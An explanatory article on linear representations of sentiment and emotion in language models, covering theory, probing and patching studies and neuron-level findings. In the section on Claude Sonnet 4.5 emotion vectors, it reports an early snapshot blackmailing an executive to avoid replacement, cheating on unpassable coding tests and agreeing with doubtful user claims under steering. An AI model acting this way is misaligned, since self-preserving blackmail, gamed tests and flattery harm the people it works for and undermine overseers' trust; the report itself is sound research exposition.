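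In the "great" and "terrible" example, weights of B and −B on the two words give a clearly positive review a score of 0.55B and a clearly negative one −0.55B. The hinge loss, a common measure of classification loss, reaches zero when the score is at least 1 on the correct side, which takes B = 1.82. If ε is 0.01 (in natural-log units, or about 0.014 bits) and γ is 1, the loss is at most 0.26. This bound is useful because a classifier that always gives a score of 0 has a hinge loss of 1. But if film reviews make up a thousandth of the training text, γ is 0.001 and the bound rises to 8.1, which is too high to be useful. The bound covers the worst case, in which the model makes all its errors on film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues expect real errors to be more evenly spread, and they prove a tighter bound for that situation.

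The bound also suggests why adding "This movie is" helps. Without the added words, "great" and "terrible" might each be a hundred times less likely as the next word, so the weights would have to be a hundred times larger, and so would the second term of the bound.

Saunshi and colleagues tested the idea on a small version of GPT-2, using linear classifiers on SST:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy with added prompt |
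|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's 768 activations | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| 768 random combinations of all the word probabilities | 67.5% | 76.4% |

The probabilities of a few well-chosen words contain most of the information the classifier needs, but not all of it, since GPT-2's activations do four or five points better.

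The theorem explains little about activations because it starts from the model's predicted probabilities. It applies to any language model, including one that only counts short sequences of words. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version for neural networks, in which the classifier's input is the average of the model's word vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the word vectors had a certain regular structure, these averages would be a linear function of the activations. In GPT-2, the best linear fit left between 18% and 39% unexplained, depending on the dataset. A classifier trained on the averages was also less accurate than one trained on the activations, at 83.3% without the prompt.

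The theorem's only assumption about the network is that its prediction loss is low. It doesn't cover how training reaches that loss or what happens inside the network. It would hold even if the network computed the probability of each word separately and had no general representation of sentiment.

### Why would the representation be a direction?

Part of the answer comes from the last step of the computation. A typical language model gives each word a probability proportional to exp(f · g), where f is the vector of activations in the last layer and g is a vector that the model has learned for that word. For any two words,

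ln [p("great") / p("terrible")] = f · (g_great − g_terrible).

The right-hand side is the position along one direction in the last layer, multiplied by a constant. In the worked example, the left-hand side rises from −2.485 to 2.485 as the probability that the review is positive goes from 0 to 1. To predict the slot correctly, a model of this kind must therefore have a direction that tracks sentiment there. It is harder to explain why "love" and "hate", or "recommend" and "avoid", should differ along the same direction as "great" and "terrible".

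*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a model of text in which hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as positive sentiment, determine the next word. The text so far determines only some of these concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes royalty but not gender, which decides between "king" and "queen". Jiang and colleagues assume that every possible next word reveals the value of every concept, so that they can find pairs of words that differ in only one concept. They give two arguments for why the vector differences within such pairs should be parallel.

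One argument assumes that the odds between a concept's two values are the same in every text that leaves the concept open, as they would be if all concepts were independent. The equation above then gives the same number for every pair of words that differ only in that concept, whichever of those texts comes before. The differences must therefore match in every direction that those texts' activations cover, though they can diverge in other directions. Constant odds are a strong assumption for sentiment, since the odds of a favourable review probably depend on the product, the price and much else.

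The other argument is about training. If a text determines a concept's value, words with the opposite value have a probability of zero. The formula exp(f · g) can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the two values further apart. Earlier work on classifiers showed that in this situation, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting the weights) settles on the direction that separates two classes by the widest margin. The separation problem is the same for every pair of words, so all the differences end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem. The argument seems better suited to language or gender than to sentiment, because even a furious review may contain the word "great", and few words have a probability near zero.

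In simulations with three to seven randomly related concepts, the differences for each concept were almost parallel, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 1.00 (1 means exactly parallel). Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 on matching sentences in pairs of languages, such as French and Spanish. The direction between the sentences was more similar to the direction between French and Spanish words than to the directions for unrelated concepts, but the match was much looser than in the simulations.

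Later work drops the assumption that each word reveals every concept. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the last layer's activations approximate a linear function of the log-probabilities of the possible combinations of concepts, given the text so far. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to individual concepts and gives sentiment as an example. For a concept with two values, the difference between the two log-probabilities is exactly the running total of log-odds, so this theory connects the total to a direction. However, the 2026 result assumes that the text so far almost completely settles the concepts. A finished review often settles its sentiment, but an opening like "This product is" doesn't, and an estimate of sentiment is most useful partway through a review.

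*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes that these theorems also apply only to the last layer, while experiments on sentiment found the strongest effects in the middle layers. The survey also lists concepts that don't form a single direction, such as the days of the week, which language models represent in a circle.

Even where a concept has a direction, the direction may depend on the context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how much it does so in a small network that processes objects with two shapes and two colours. They compare the direction from circles to squares among red objects with the same direction among blue objects, and call the cosine similarity between them α. In reviews, one could similarly compare the direction from bad to good for kettles and for films. At the end of training,

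α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x measures how strongly shape and colour interact in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape alone, and ν_y measures the same thing in the outputs the network must produce. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6. If either is zero, α is 1 and shape has the same direction for both colours. Sentiment interacts with subject matter, since "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a kettle. A lower α also makes a probe fitted in one context less accurate in another.

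Yang and colleagues derived this formula for a network with only linear steps, trained to minimise squared error, so it can't give a figure for a language model. They also trained a deep image network, in which α rose, then fell, and levelled off well below 1. So perfect alignment, which Jiang and colleagues derive as the limit of unending training, may be uncommon in practice.

### Small savings, and one unit or many

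If prediction makes a network represent sentiment, the network should be late or poor at learning concepts that save few bits. Sentiment itself saves few. With odds of 5 to 1, S contains only 0.65 bits of information, so over a whole review, a model that received S at the start would save at most 0.65 bits compared with one that made the best possible estimate of S as it went along. Estimating S instead of ignoring it can save more, because the estimate is useful repeatedly. In a review with ten slots like the one in the example, related to one another only through S, receiving S would save 2.4 bits compared with ignoring sentiment, so estimating it would save at least 1.7 bits. The 2017 network's loss on an average review was about 515 bits, so the saving in this example is about a third of one percent of the loss.

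Learning spelling, common phrases and grammar must reduce prediction error far more than learning sentiment does, so a network should learn most of those first. It should also represent sentiment less well if its training text rarely depends on a writer's opinion. Radford and colleagues likewise considered it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books to preserve the exact sentiment of a review, or a model trained on reviews to represent the precise content of an image caption. Their network's poor results on image descriptions fit this view. So do NVIDIA's training runs, in which the networks that predicted reviews badly also classified sentiment badly. But these results compare finished networks, so they don't show when a single network learns sentiment during training.

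The simplicity of a pattern probably matters as well as the number of bits it saves. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies which found that language models learn simple correlations, such as which pairs of words tend to occur together, before more complicated ones. Much of a review's sentiment is visible in individual words, so a network might learn a crude representation of sentiment early, despite the small saving, and only later learn to handle cases like "not terrible".

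The account predicts that a network will hold a number for sentiment, but not that it will hold it in one unit. The last step depends only on the products f · g, which don't change if every f and every g is rotated in the same way. That step therefore works equally well whether sentiment occupies one unit or is spread over a thousand. But the LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, so rotation does affect how they work. The network has to keep only one gate open to preserve a total held in one unit, but a thousand if the total is spread over a thousand units. This makes Radford and colleagues' second guess plausible.

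However, the LSTMs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained had the same kind of gates, and their individual units' activity looked inscrutable even though the state as a whole moved along a line. Gates therefore don't guarantee a readable sentiment unit, and they may not be necessary for one either. Radford and colleagues mention that word2vec, which learns word vectors without gates, also produces small groups of coordinates strongly associated with specific tasks.

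### The writer's state or the statistics of words?

So far, S could be any hidden cause of word choice. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that S corresponds to something about the writer. He claims that language models, when predicting text, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect the text the models generate.

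Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. One type of author believes one set of statements, a second believes another set, and a third believes both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by one author, without stating the author's type. Andreas trained an LSTM language model on 10,000 such articles. After five tokens of a new article, a linear probe on the network's activations identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average state for articles by the first type, 89% of its output was consistent with that type, and the rest was consistent with the third. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, a network can predict an individual article better if it tracks which type of author is writing.

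Product reviewers disagree with one another about whether a product is good, but each review is usually coherent. Andreas therefore interprets the sentiment neuron as a representation of the reviewer's intention to express a positive or negative attitude towards the product. In his view, the experiment in which Radford and colleagues held the neuron at a fixed value shows that this representation also influences the text the network generates.

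A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that they are about writers. In the encyclopedia, an author's type is just a rule about which statements appear together, and a network that had learned the rule would produce everything that Andreas observed. The same applies to reviews, because a hidden sentiment changes how often words appear together. If a review contains two slots like the one in the worked example, "terrible" fills both three times as often as it would if the slots were unrelated, while "great" fills one and "terrible" the other less than half as often as it would if they were unrelated. The theorem by Saunshi and colleagues also supports the sceptic, because it guarantees good sentiment classification even from a model that only counts word sequences, as long as the model predicts well enough.

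Evidence about other concepts shows how much word counts can explain. Language models represent the months of the year in a circle, and Karkada and colleagues found the same circle in word vectors learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other in Wikipedia. They prove that the circle follows if the frequency with which two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to the time of year, which affects how often many other words occur together, so those words still contain enough information to put the months in order. If sentiment works the same way, which they didn't test, a network could learn it from word counts because one hidden variable affects so many words. Statistics and hidden causes would then be compatible explanations, and the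 disagreement would be over how much the network represents beyond simple word associations.

Reviews whose wording doesn't match the reviewer's opinion, such as sarcastic ones, can help to settle this. A network that tracks only word associations should misclassify them, while one that represents the reviewer's attitude should not. The evidence from the 2017 network is mixed. Its sentiment unit responded to more than single words, but adding the word "Wonderful" could outweigh a short complaint. Andreas considers attitude towards a product a relatively low-level intention, and he thinks that representing anything finer would almost certainly require a better command of syntax than this network had.

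## How do today's language models represent sentiment and emotion?

The sentiment neuron belonged to an LSTM trained only on product reviews. Almost all current language models are transformers trained on general web text. A transformer computes a separate vector for each token, whereas an LSTM carries one vector forward through the text. Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers that add their outputs to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Attention heads inside the layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The residual stream has no equivalent of the LSTM's gates, so there is less reason to expect a single unit to represent a concept.

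Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that sentiment in transformers lies along a direction that draws on many units. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), they also tested full-length film reviews and repeated some experiments on other model families, including Gemma and Qwen.

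### A direction from sixty adjectives

Tigges and colleagues began with template prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They recorded the activations at the adjective and used several methods to look for a sentiment direction. K-means clustering, which uses no labels, divided the activations for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two groups, and they took the direction from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. They also used a logistic-regression probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead relies on the model's predictions, adjusting a direction until swapping positions along it between a positive and a negative prompt has the largest possible effect on the predicted next word.

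The methods found similar directions. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, the k-means and probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95, and the DAS direction had similarities of 0.82 and 0.86 with them. Random directions scored below 0.02. By the few-label measure, sentiment was about as salient as possible, because k-means needed no labels. However, the prompts differed mainly in whether their wording was favourable, so sentiment was the obvious way to divide them.

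The directions also track sentiment in ordinary web text, at least at the extremes. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens in the top and bottom 0.1% along each direction and asked GPT-4 to judge their sentiment. GPT-4's judgments matched the k-means direction for 86% of its tokens and the probe's direction for 91%. Most tokens between the extremes were neutral.

After the first few layers, a word's position along the sentiment direction depends on its context. In the smallest GPT-2 model, "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side in later layers, while "like" in "I don't like you" moves the other way. When k-means was used to find the direction, the word changed sides in 26 of 27 such examples.

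### Swapping positions along the direction

To find out whether the models use this direction, Tigges and colleagues used directional patching. They paired a positive prompt with a negative one of the same length and ran the model on the negative prompt. At a chosen layer, they replaced its position along the direction with the positive prompt's position:

a′ = a_neg + (a_pos · d − a_neg · d) d.

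Here a_neg and a_pos are the activation vectors for the negative and positive prompts, and d is the direction, with length 1. If a_neg has a component of −2 along d and a_pos has a component of 3, the patch adds 5d to a_neg and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. If the model then predicts "great" where it had predicted "terrible", the direction influences the prediction.

The harder test used phrases from SST, none of which had played any part in finding the directions. Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" after each phrase and compared the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative". These are the results for Pythia-1.4b, at the best layer for each method:

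| Direction | Template predictions that flipped | SST predictions that flipped | Average shift on SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

In the last column, 100% means the patch exactly reversed the model's preference, and 50% means it left the model with no preference. The DAS patch shifted predictions by 47% on average, close to the 50% mark, so it makes sense that about half of them flipped.

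The three directions are similar, but the DAS direction flipped more than three times as many SST predictions as the probe's. DAS selects a direction by its effect on the model's output, while a probe finds where positive and negative texts differ. This is another case in which the easiest direction to decode isn't quite the one the model uses.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that DAS can overfit to its dataset or push the activations into states that the model would never reach by itself. When they let DAS use three dimensions instead of one, it still flipped 95.5% of the template predictions but only 39.4% of those on SST, which looks like overfitting. The one-dimensional direction is more convincing because it transferred better to text from a different source.

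### Removing the direction

To measure how much Pythia-2.8b depends on the DAS direction, Tigges and colleagues fixed each token's activation along that direction at an average value in every layer. Nobody reported a test like this for the 2017 unit.

| Activations held at their average | SST accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random directions, all tokens | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% |
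| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% |
| Whole vector, commas only | 81% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so removing the sentiment direction eliminated 38 of the model's 50 percentage points above chance. On full IMDB reviews, the same intervention reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%. The model kept some ability in both cases, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that other components may account for it.

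The starting score was 100% because the SST ablation used only sentences that the model already classified correctly. The sentences also had to contain a comma. The patching test left out the 17% of phrases that Pythia-1.4b got wrong. The comparison with random directions shows that the drop isn't just general damage, but the selected texts probably express sentiment more clearly than average. The direction might matter less for sentences on which these models struggle.

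The models are also small by current standards. Every prompt in these tests leads up to a word that depends on sentiment, so the experiments show that the models use the direction to predict such words. They don't measure how much worse the models would predict ordinary text without it.

### Sentiment stored at commas

Holding the sentiment direction constant at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total drop, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. Holding the entire vector constant at each comma lowered accuracy by only one point more, so sentiment is almost the only information at the commas that this task requires. Tigges and colleagues call this the "summarization motif", in which attention heads collect the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it, and later heads retrieve it from there.

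They measured the effect with short stories. In one, Jack loves parties and Carl hates them, and the model has to predict whether Jack feels excited or nervous about an invitation. They swapped the information that attention heads could copy from the phrases about liking or hating parties, from the punctuation, or from both. The model's preference for the original answer fell by 38% when they swapped only the phrases, 37% for only the punctuation, and 75% for both. So about half of the influence passes through commas and full stops.

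The full stops' share of the effect grows as more text separates the phrases from the question. With no extra text, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, it had 1.15 times the effect. A transformer can store a summary at a full stop and retrieve it later, whereas an LSTM has to hold its running total through every word in between.

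### Layer by layer in Llama models

If models store sentiment at punctuation in the middle of a text, a probe on the final token may miss some of it. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining the tokens' activations, such as averaging them or taking only the last one. It tested three instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and found that using the last token wasn't consistently best.

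Even with only the final token, their best probes classified about 90% of film reviews correctly in the middle layers of all three models. In patching experiments, Tigges and colleagues also found that their directions transferred best to SST near the middle of the model. They speculate that models form abstract concepts there, after the first layers have processed individual words.

An accuracy of 90% is slightly below the 91.8% that Radford and colleagues reached on SST in 2017 with a far smaller network, though they trained theirs only on reviews. A general model with billions of parameters seems to tell positive from negative about as well as a small specialised one.

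Di Palma and colleagues also found that probes were up to 14% more accurate than prompting the same models to classify the text. A model's activations can therefore indicate a text's sentiment more accurately than its answer to a prompt does.

For six finer categories (joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise), probes worked best in earlier layers. This may be because short emotional texts often contain a word that indicates the emotion, and early layers represent individual words well.

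### A shared direction and what it leaves out

Favourable and unfavourable reviews also differ in subject and style, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between the activations they produce is due to sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, built a dataset to separate these factors. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome. In one, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation and either tells everyone clearly or leaves people waiting. GPT-4o wrote each version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers).

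For each pair, Du and colleagues subtracted the activation vector of the negative text from that of the positive one. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction, then tested it on 33 other events. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average differences for the new events pointed in nearly the same direction, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. But in a typical pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

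Both results can be true because averaging removes whatever is peculiar to each pair. Suppose that every difference has a shared part of length 1 and a remainder of length 2, which is perpendicular to it and points a different way in each pair. The shared part then accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the squared length, and the cosine similarity between a single difference and the shared direction is 0.45. In an average over n pairs, the shared part still has length 1, but the remainders largely cancel, and their typical length shrinks to 2/√n. The cosine similarity rises to about

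1 / √(1 + 4/n).

This is 0.94 for 33 pairs and 0.985 for 132 pairs (33 events in four tones). The reported figures fall between these values, as expected if the four versions of an event have partly similar remainders.

A large remainder isn't surprising, because the two restaurant texts differ in what happened as well as in whether it was good, and the activations have to represent both. A random direction in these models, which have thousands of dimensions, would typically account for less than a tenth of one percent.

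After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still tell which tone or audience a new pair belonged to, so some of the remainder is systematic. Their accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of results with shuffled labels by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and 5 to 33 for audience. The direction separating good from bad news therefore differs slightly between formal and casual writing. This fits the analysis by Yang and colleagues, in which a concept's direction varies with context if the concept and context interact.

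It is less clear whether this variation affects the models' output. Du and colleagues erased the parts related to tone and audience from the recorded differences, not from a running model. They did add a tone vector, perpendicular to the sentiment direction, to Llama as it generated text. GPT-4o judged the result closer to the intended tone than a control in 92.8% of 608 comparisons, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the correct outcome, good or bad. Tone and sentiment can evidently change separately. But they had averaged the tone vector over positive and negative texts, so it represents tone in general, not how sentiment varies with tone.

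### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sentiment corresponds roughly to valence. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the wider range of emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

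They used 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion, about 205,000 stories in all. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion vector is the average for that emotion minus the average across emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated features, they also removed from the vectors the main directions in which activations varied across a set of neutral texts.

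The vectors in Claude differed most in valence, or how pleasant the emotions are. The direction along which they varied most accounted for 26% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second accounted for 15% and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained by the two together. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar structure, with a correlation of 0.89 between valence and the first component alone. With several components, the correlations were 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and the emotions formed a circle like the one in a well-known psychological model. One direction can separate joy from grief, but at least one more is needed to separate grief from fury.

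This structure alone doesn't show that a model represents what characters feel. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran a comparable test using fixed word vectors instead of a language model's activations. He took stories about twelve emotions, written under instructions not to name the emotion, and averaged the vectors for each story's words, ignoring order. These averages identified the emotion with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen story about an emotion scores higher for it than a randomly chosen story about another, so 0.5 is chance. Barenholtz used stories by a different model because the originals weren't available. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that simple word vectors might reveal a similar arrangement of emotions.

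Stronger evidence comes from prompts that barely differ in wording. In one example, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams did not systematically affect the emotion vectors in early layers, but it made the "terrified" vector more active in later layers. An average of word vectors could hardly detect this danger, because only one digit changed.

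### What steering with the vectors changed

Sofroniew and colleagues then added emotion vectors to the model's activations, a method known as steering. In one experiment, Claude chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity's description raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity rated 212 points above another would be chosen about 77% of the time.

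Steering also affected behaviour with no obvious connection to sentiment. In one test scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. These were the rates when the researchers added or subtracted a vector at 5% of the typical length of the activations:

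| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 72% | 0% |
| "Calm" | 0% | 66% |

The blackmail experiments used an early snapshot of the model. The released version rarely behaves this way, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers.

The same two vectors had a similar effect on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector at twice that strength, and in about 70% when they added it. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users' doubtful claims, and subtracting them made it harsher.

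Steering can force a model into states it wouldn't otherwise reach. But even without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active on the versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail. That makes it more likely that the vector plays some part in the model's normal behaviour.

### Pretraining and later training

After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues think the emotion vectors come largely from pretraining. Their reasoning resembles the hidden-variable account of reviews, except that the hidden variable is an emotion, such as a customer's frustration, rather than sentiment.

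Claude's emotion representations aren't specific to the assistant that post-training creates. Emotion vectors from conversations between generic characters were very similar to those from conversations between a user and an AI assistant. The vectors also responded similarly before and after post-training, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones.

They report that post-training changed how strongly the vectors activate just before Claude replies. Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less active. The changes were similar for neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90.

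The evidence that the vectors are inherited from pretraining is less direct than the unqualified claim in Anthropic's summary suggests. Sofroniew and colleagues applied one set of vectors to both versions of the model and assumed that the vectors kept their meaning, without measuring whether post-training had changed the directions themselves. They also didn't vary the pretraining data, so the study can't show which kinds of text gave rise to the vectors.

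### Is "one direction for sentiment" a fair summary?

A single direction is a good approximation of how language models represent sentiment if the question is only whether a text is favourable. A direction found from a few dozen adjectives also works on real reviews, small models depend on it for most of their accuracy, and larger models have one that is nearly the same across events, tones and audiences. Treating sentiment as one direction is still a slight simplification, since similar directions differed threefold in how many SST predictions they could flip.

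A single summary of a text's sentiment fails when the text contains more than one person's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted one set of emotion vectors for the current speaker in a conversation and another for the other person. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, but the emotions were arranged similarly within each set. The vectors didn't depend on whether the speaker was the user or the assistant. A model can therefore represent the anger in a complaint separately from the calm in the reply.

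An emotion's valence (whether it is positive or negative) is also a poor guide to how it affects behaviour. Adding the "happy" vector made blackmail less frequent, but so did adding the "sad" one, while adding "desperate", another unpleasant emotion, made it more frequent. Mild steering towards anger raised the blackmail rate, but strong steering lowered it, because the model then tended to expose the affair to the whole company and lose its leverage.

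## Do models learn topic, language and other properties of a text in the same way?

OpenAI didn't think the sentiment neuron was a special case. In its 2017 post, it described the phenomenon as "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict the next step in their inputs. Radford and colleagues also noted that earlier researchers had found units for quotation and for position within a line, and wrote that the sentiment unit was in many ways "just a scaled up example of the same phenomena".

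Researchers have since found units or directions for a text's language, document type and topic, but the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. An ablation shows that at least one small model relies on a single unit for French. For topic, most of the evidence shows only that models reflect which words occur together.

### Quotation marks and line breaks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. One unit's value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly with each character until the next line break. Another unit was active only inside quotation marks. Other units were active inside comments or inside the brackets after "if", and one grew more active as the code became more deeply indented.

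Tracking line length and open braces helps a model predict text. Karpathy and colleagues compared their LSTM with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. Their copy of *War and Peace* has a line break about every 70 characters, so a model that counts characters can predict the next break. The LSTM gave line breaks a clearly higher probability than the other model did. It was also better at predicting the closing braces that end a block of code. Its advantage was slight when the opening brace was within 20 characters, grew up to a distance of about 60, and then slowly shrank.

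This comparison shows that the network carries such information further than 20 characters, but not that it uses these units to do so. The evidence for the individual units comes from looking at passages coloured by a unit's value, and Karpathy and colleagues didn't ablate any of them.

The quotation unit stayed active through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training procedure could trace errors back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones. They also found units whose forget gates were almost always close to 1, which a unit would need in order to keep a running total of the evidence about sentiment.

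Tracking quotations is less like tracking sentiment in how the network works out the value. A quotation mark directly shows where a quotation starts or ends, but a reviewer's opinion is mostly unstated, so the network has to estimate it from many uncertain clues.

### Units for kinds of word

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained linear classifiers to predict properties of each word from the units of LSTM language models and translation models, then ranked the units by their weight in the classifiers. In an English-to-French translation model, one unit responded most strongly to the names of months, another to negations such as "no" and "neither", and a third to numbers. The month unit's top ten words were nine months and "presidential". Another unit's value rose from negative at the start of a sentence to positive at the end, much like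 the line-position unit.

These units track classes of words rather than topics, since a text on any topic can mention August. Classes with a short, fixed list of words needed few units, and a couple were enough for months. Nouns, verbs and place names, whose lists are open-ended, were spread over several dozen. A topic such as football also has an open-ended vocabulary, so these results suggest that it would be spread over many units too.

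A classifier on the language model's activations identified English parts of speech with 92.9% accuracy, but assigning each word its most common part of speech gave 91.6%. Most of the score therefore required only knowing the word. The part-of-speech information was also redundant, as Donnelly and Roegiest found for sentiment. When Dalvi and colleagues retrained the classifier on only the lowest-ranked 20% of units, it still reached 79.2%, compared with 89.4% for the highest-ranked 20%.

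Their ablation used a different ranking, which needs no labels. They trained three networks on separate thirds of the data and ranked each unit by how closely its activity matched that of the most similar unit in another network. Setting the top 50 units (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. The pattern was the same in the language models. This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim of generality, because the units that matter most are the ones that separately trained networks share. It doesn't show how much the month unit or the negation unit matters by itself.

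### French, Go and patents

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for units in seven Pythia transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked in the feed-forward layers, where a nonlinear step acts on each unit separately. Because of this step, a concept should be more likely to line up with a single unit there than in the residual stream.

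They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use at most k units. With k = 1, a probe picks out the single unit that best identifies a property. They averaged each text's activations and trained probes to identify the language of European Parliament documents, the programming language of files from GitHub, and the part of the training data a text came from. They found units that are active almost only in French, in Go code or in US patent documents. An average can't distinguish a unit for French from a unit for French nouns, so they also checked the activations token by token.

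A model can use such units to distinguish identical tokens in different contexts. For example, many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one unit in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on it only in Go code.

Gurnee and colleagues then set single units to zero while the model ran and measured how well it predicted ordinary text. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one unit raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. Removing these context units had little effect on other kinds of text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one unit raised the loss by only 0.2%.

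The larger model has about 44 times as many of these units, and the effect was 40 times smaller. The larger model may spread the same information over more units, or other units may make up for a missing one. Gurnee and colleagues also describe a third possibility, that a larger model splits a broad concept into finer ones. For instance, a small model might have one unit for text in capitals, while a large one has separate units for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. Removing a whole direction, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment, would better show how much the larger model depends on recognising French.

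The labels are also less exact than they seem. The French unit is active on French names in English text, and many of the code units are inactive in comments. A unit that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses. But fewer than half of its activations were on titles. Most of the rest were on section headings, which are so rare among all tokens that they hardly affected the score.

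A similar check found the units closest to topic. Gurnee and colleagues had searched for units that identify types of athlete by name. Most of those they found were active on any word related to a particular sport, so they are better described as sport units. The exception was the supposed hockey unit, which seemed to be about Canada.

All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so the results on single units may not describe current systems. The more recent results, from Jiang and colleagues on languages and from Du and colleagues on tone and audience, concern directions instead of units. Tone and audience are also closer to style than to topic.

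### Topic as a hidden variable

Statisticians often describe topic with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each document as a mixture of topics, such as 70% cooking and 30% gardening. The model produces each word by picking a topic according to these shares and then picking a word according to that topic's probabilities. A reader sees only the words, so the mixture is a hidden variable, like the sentiment of a review.

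Take an invented language with three words. In the cooking topic, "oven" has a probability of 0.6, "soil" 0.1 and "water" 0.3. Gardening has the same probabilities with "oven" and "soil" swapped. Suppose that documents are either all cooking, half cooking and half gardening, or all gardening, and that the three kinds are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives these estimates as a document goes on (some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding):

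| Text so far | All cooking | Half and half | All gardening | Probability that "oven" is next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| oven | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| oven water | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| oven water oven | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
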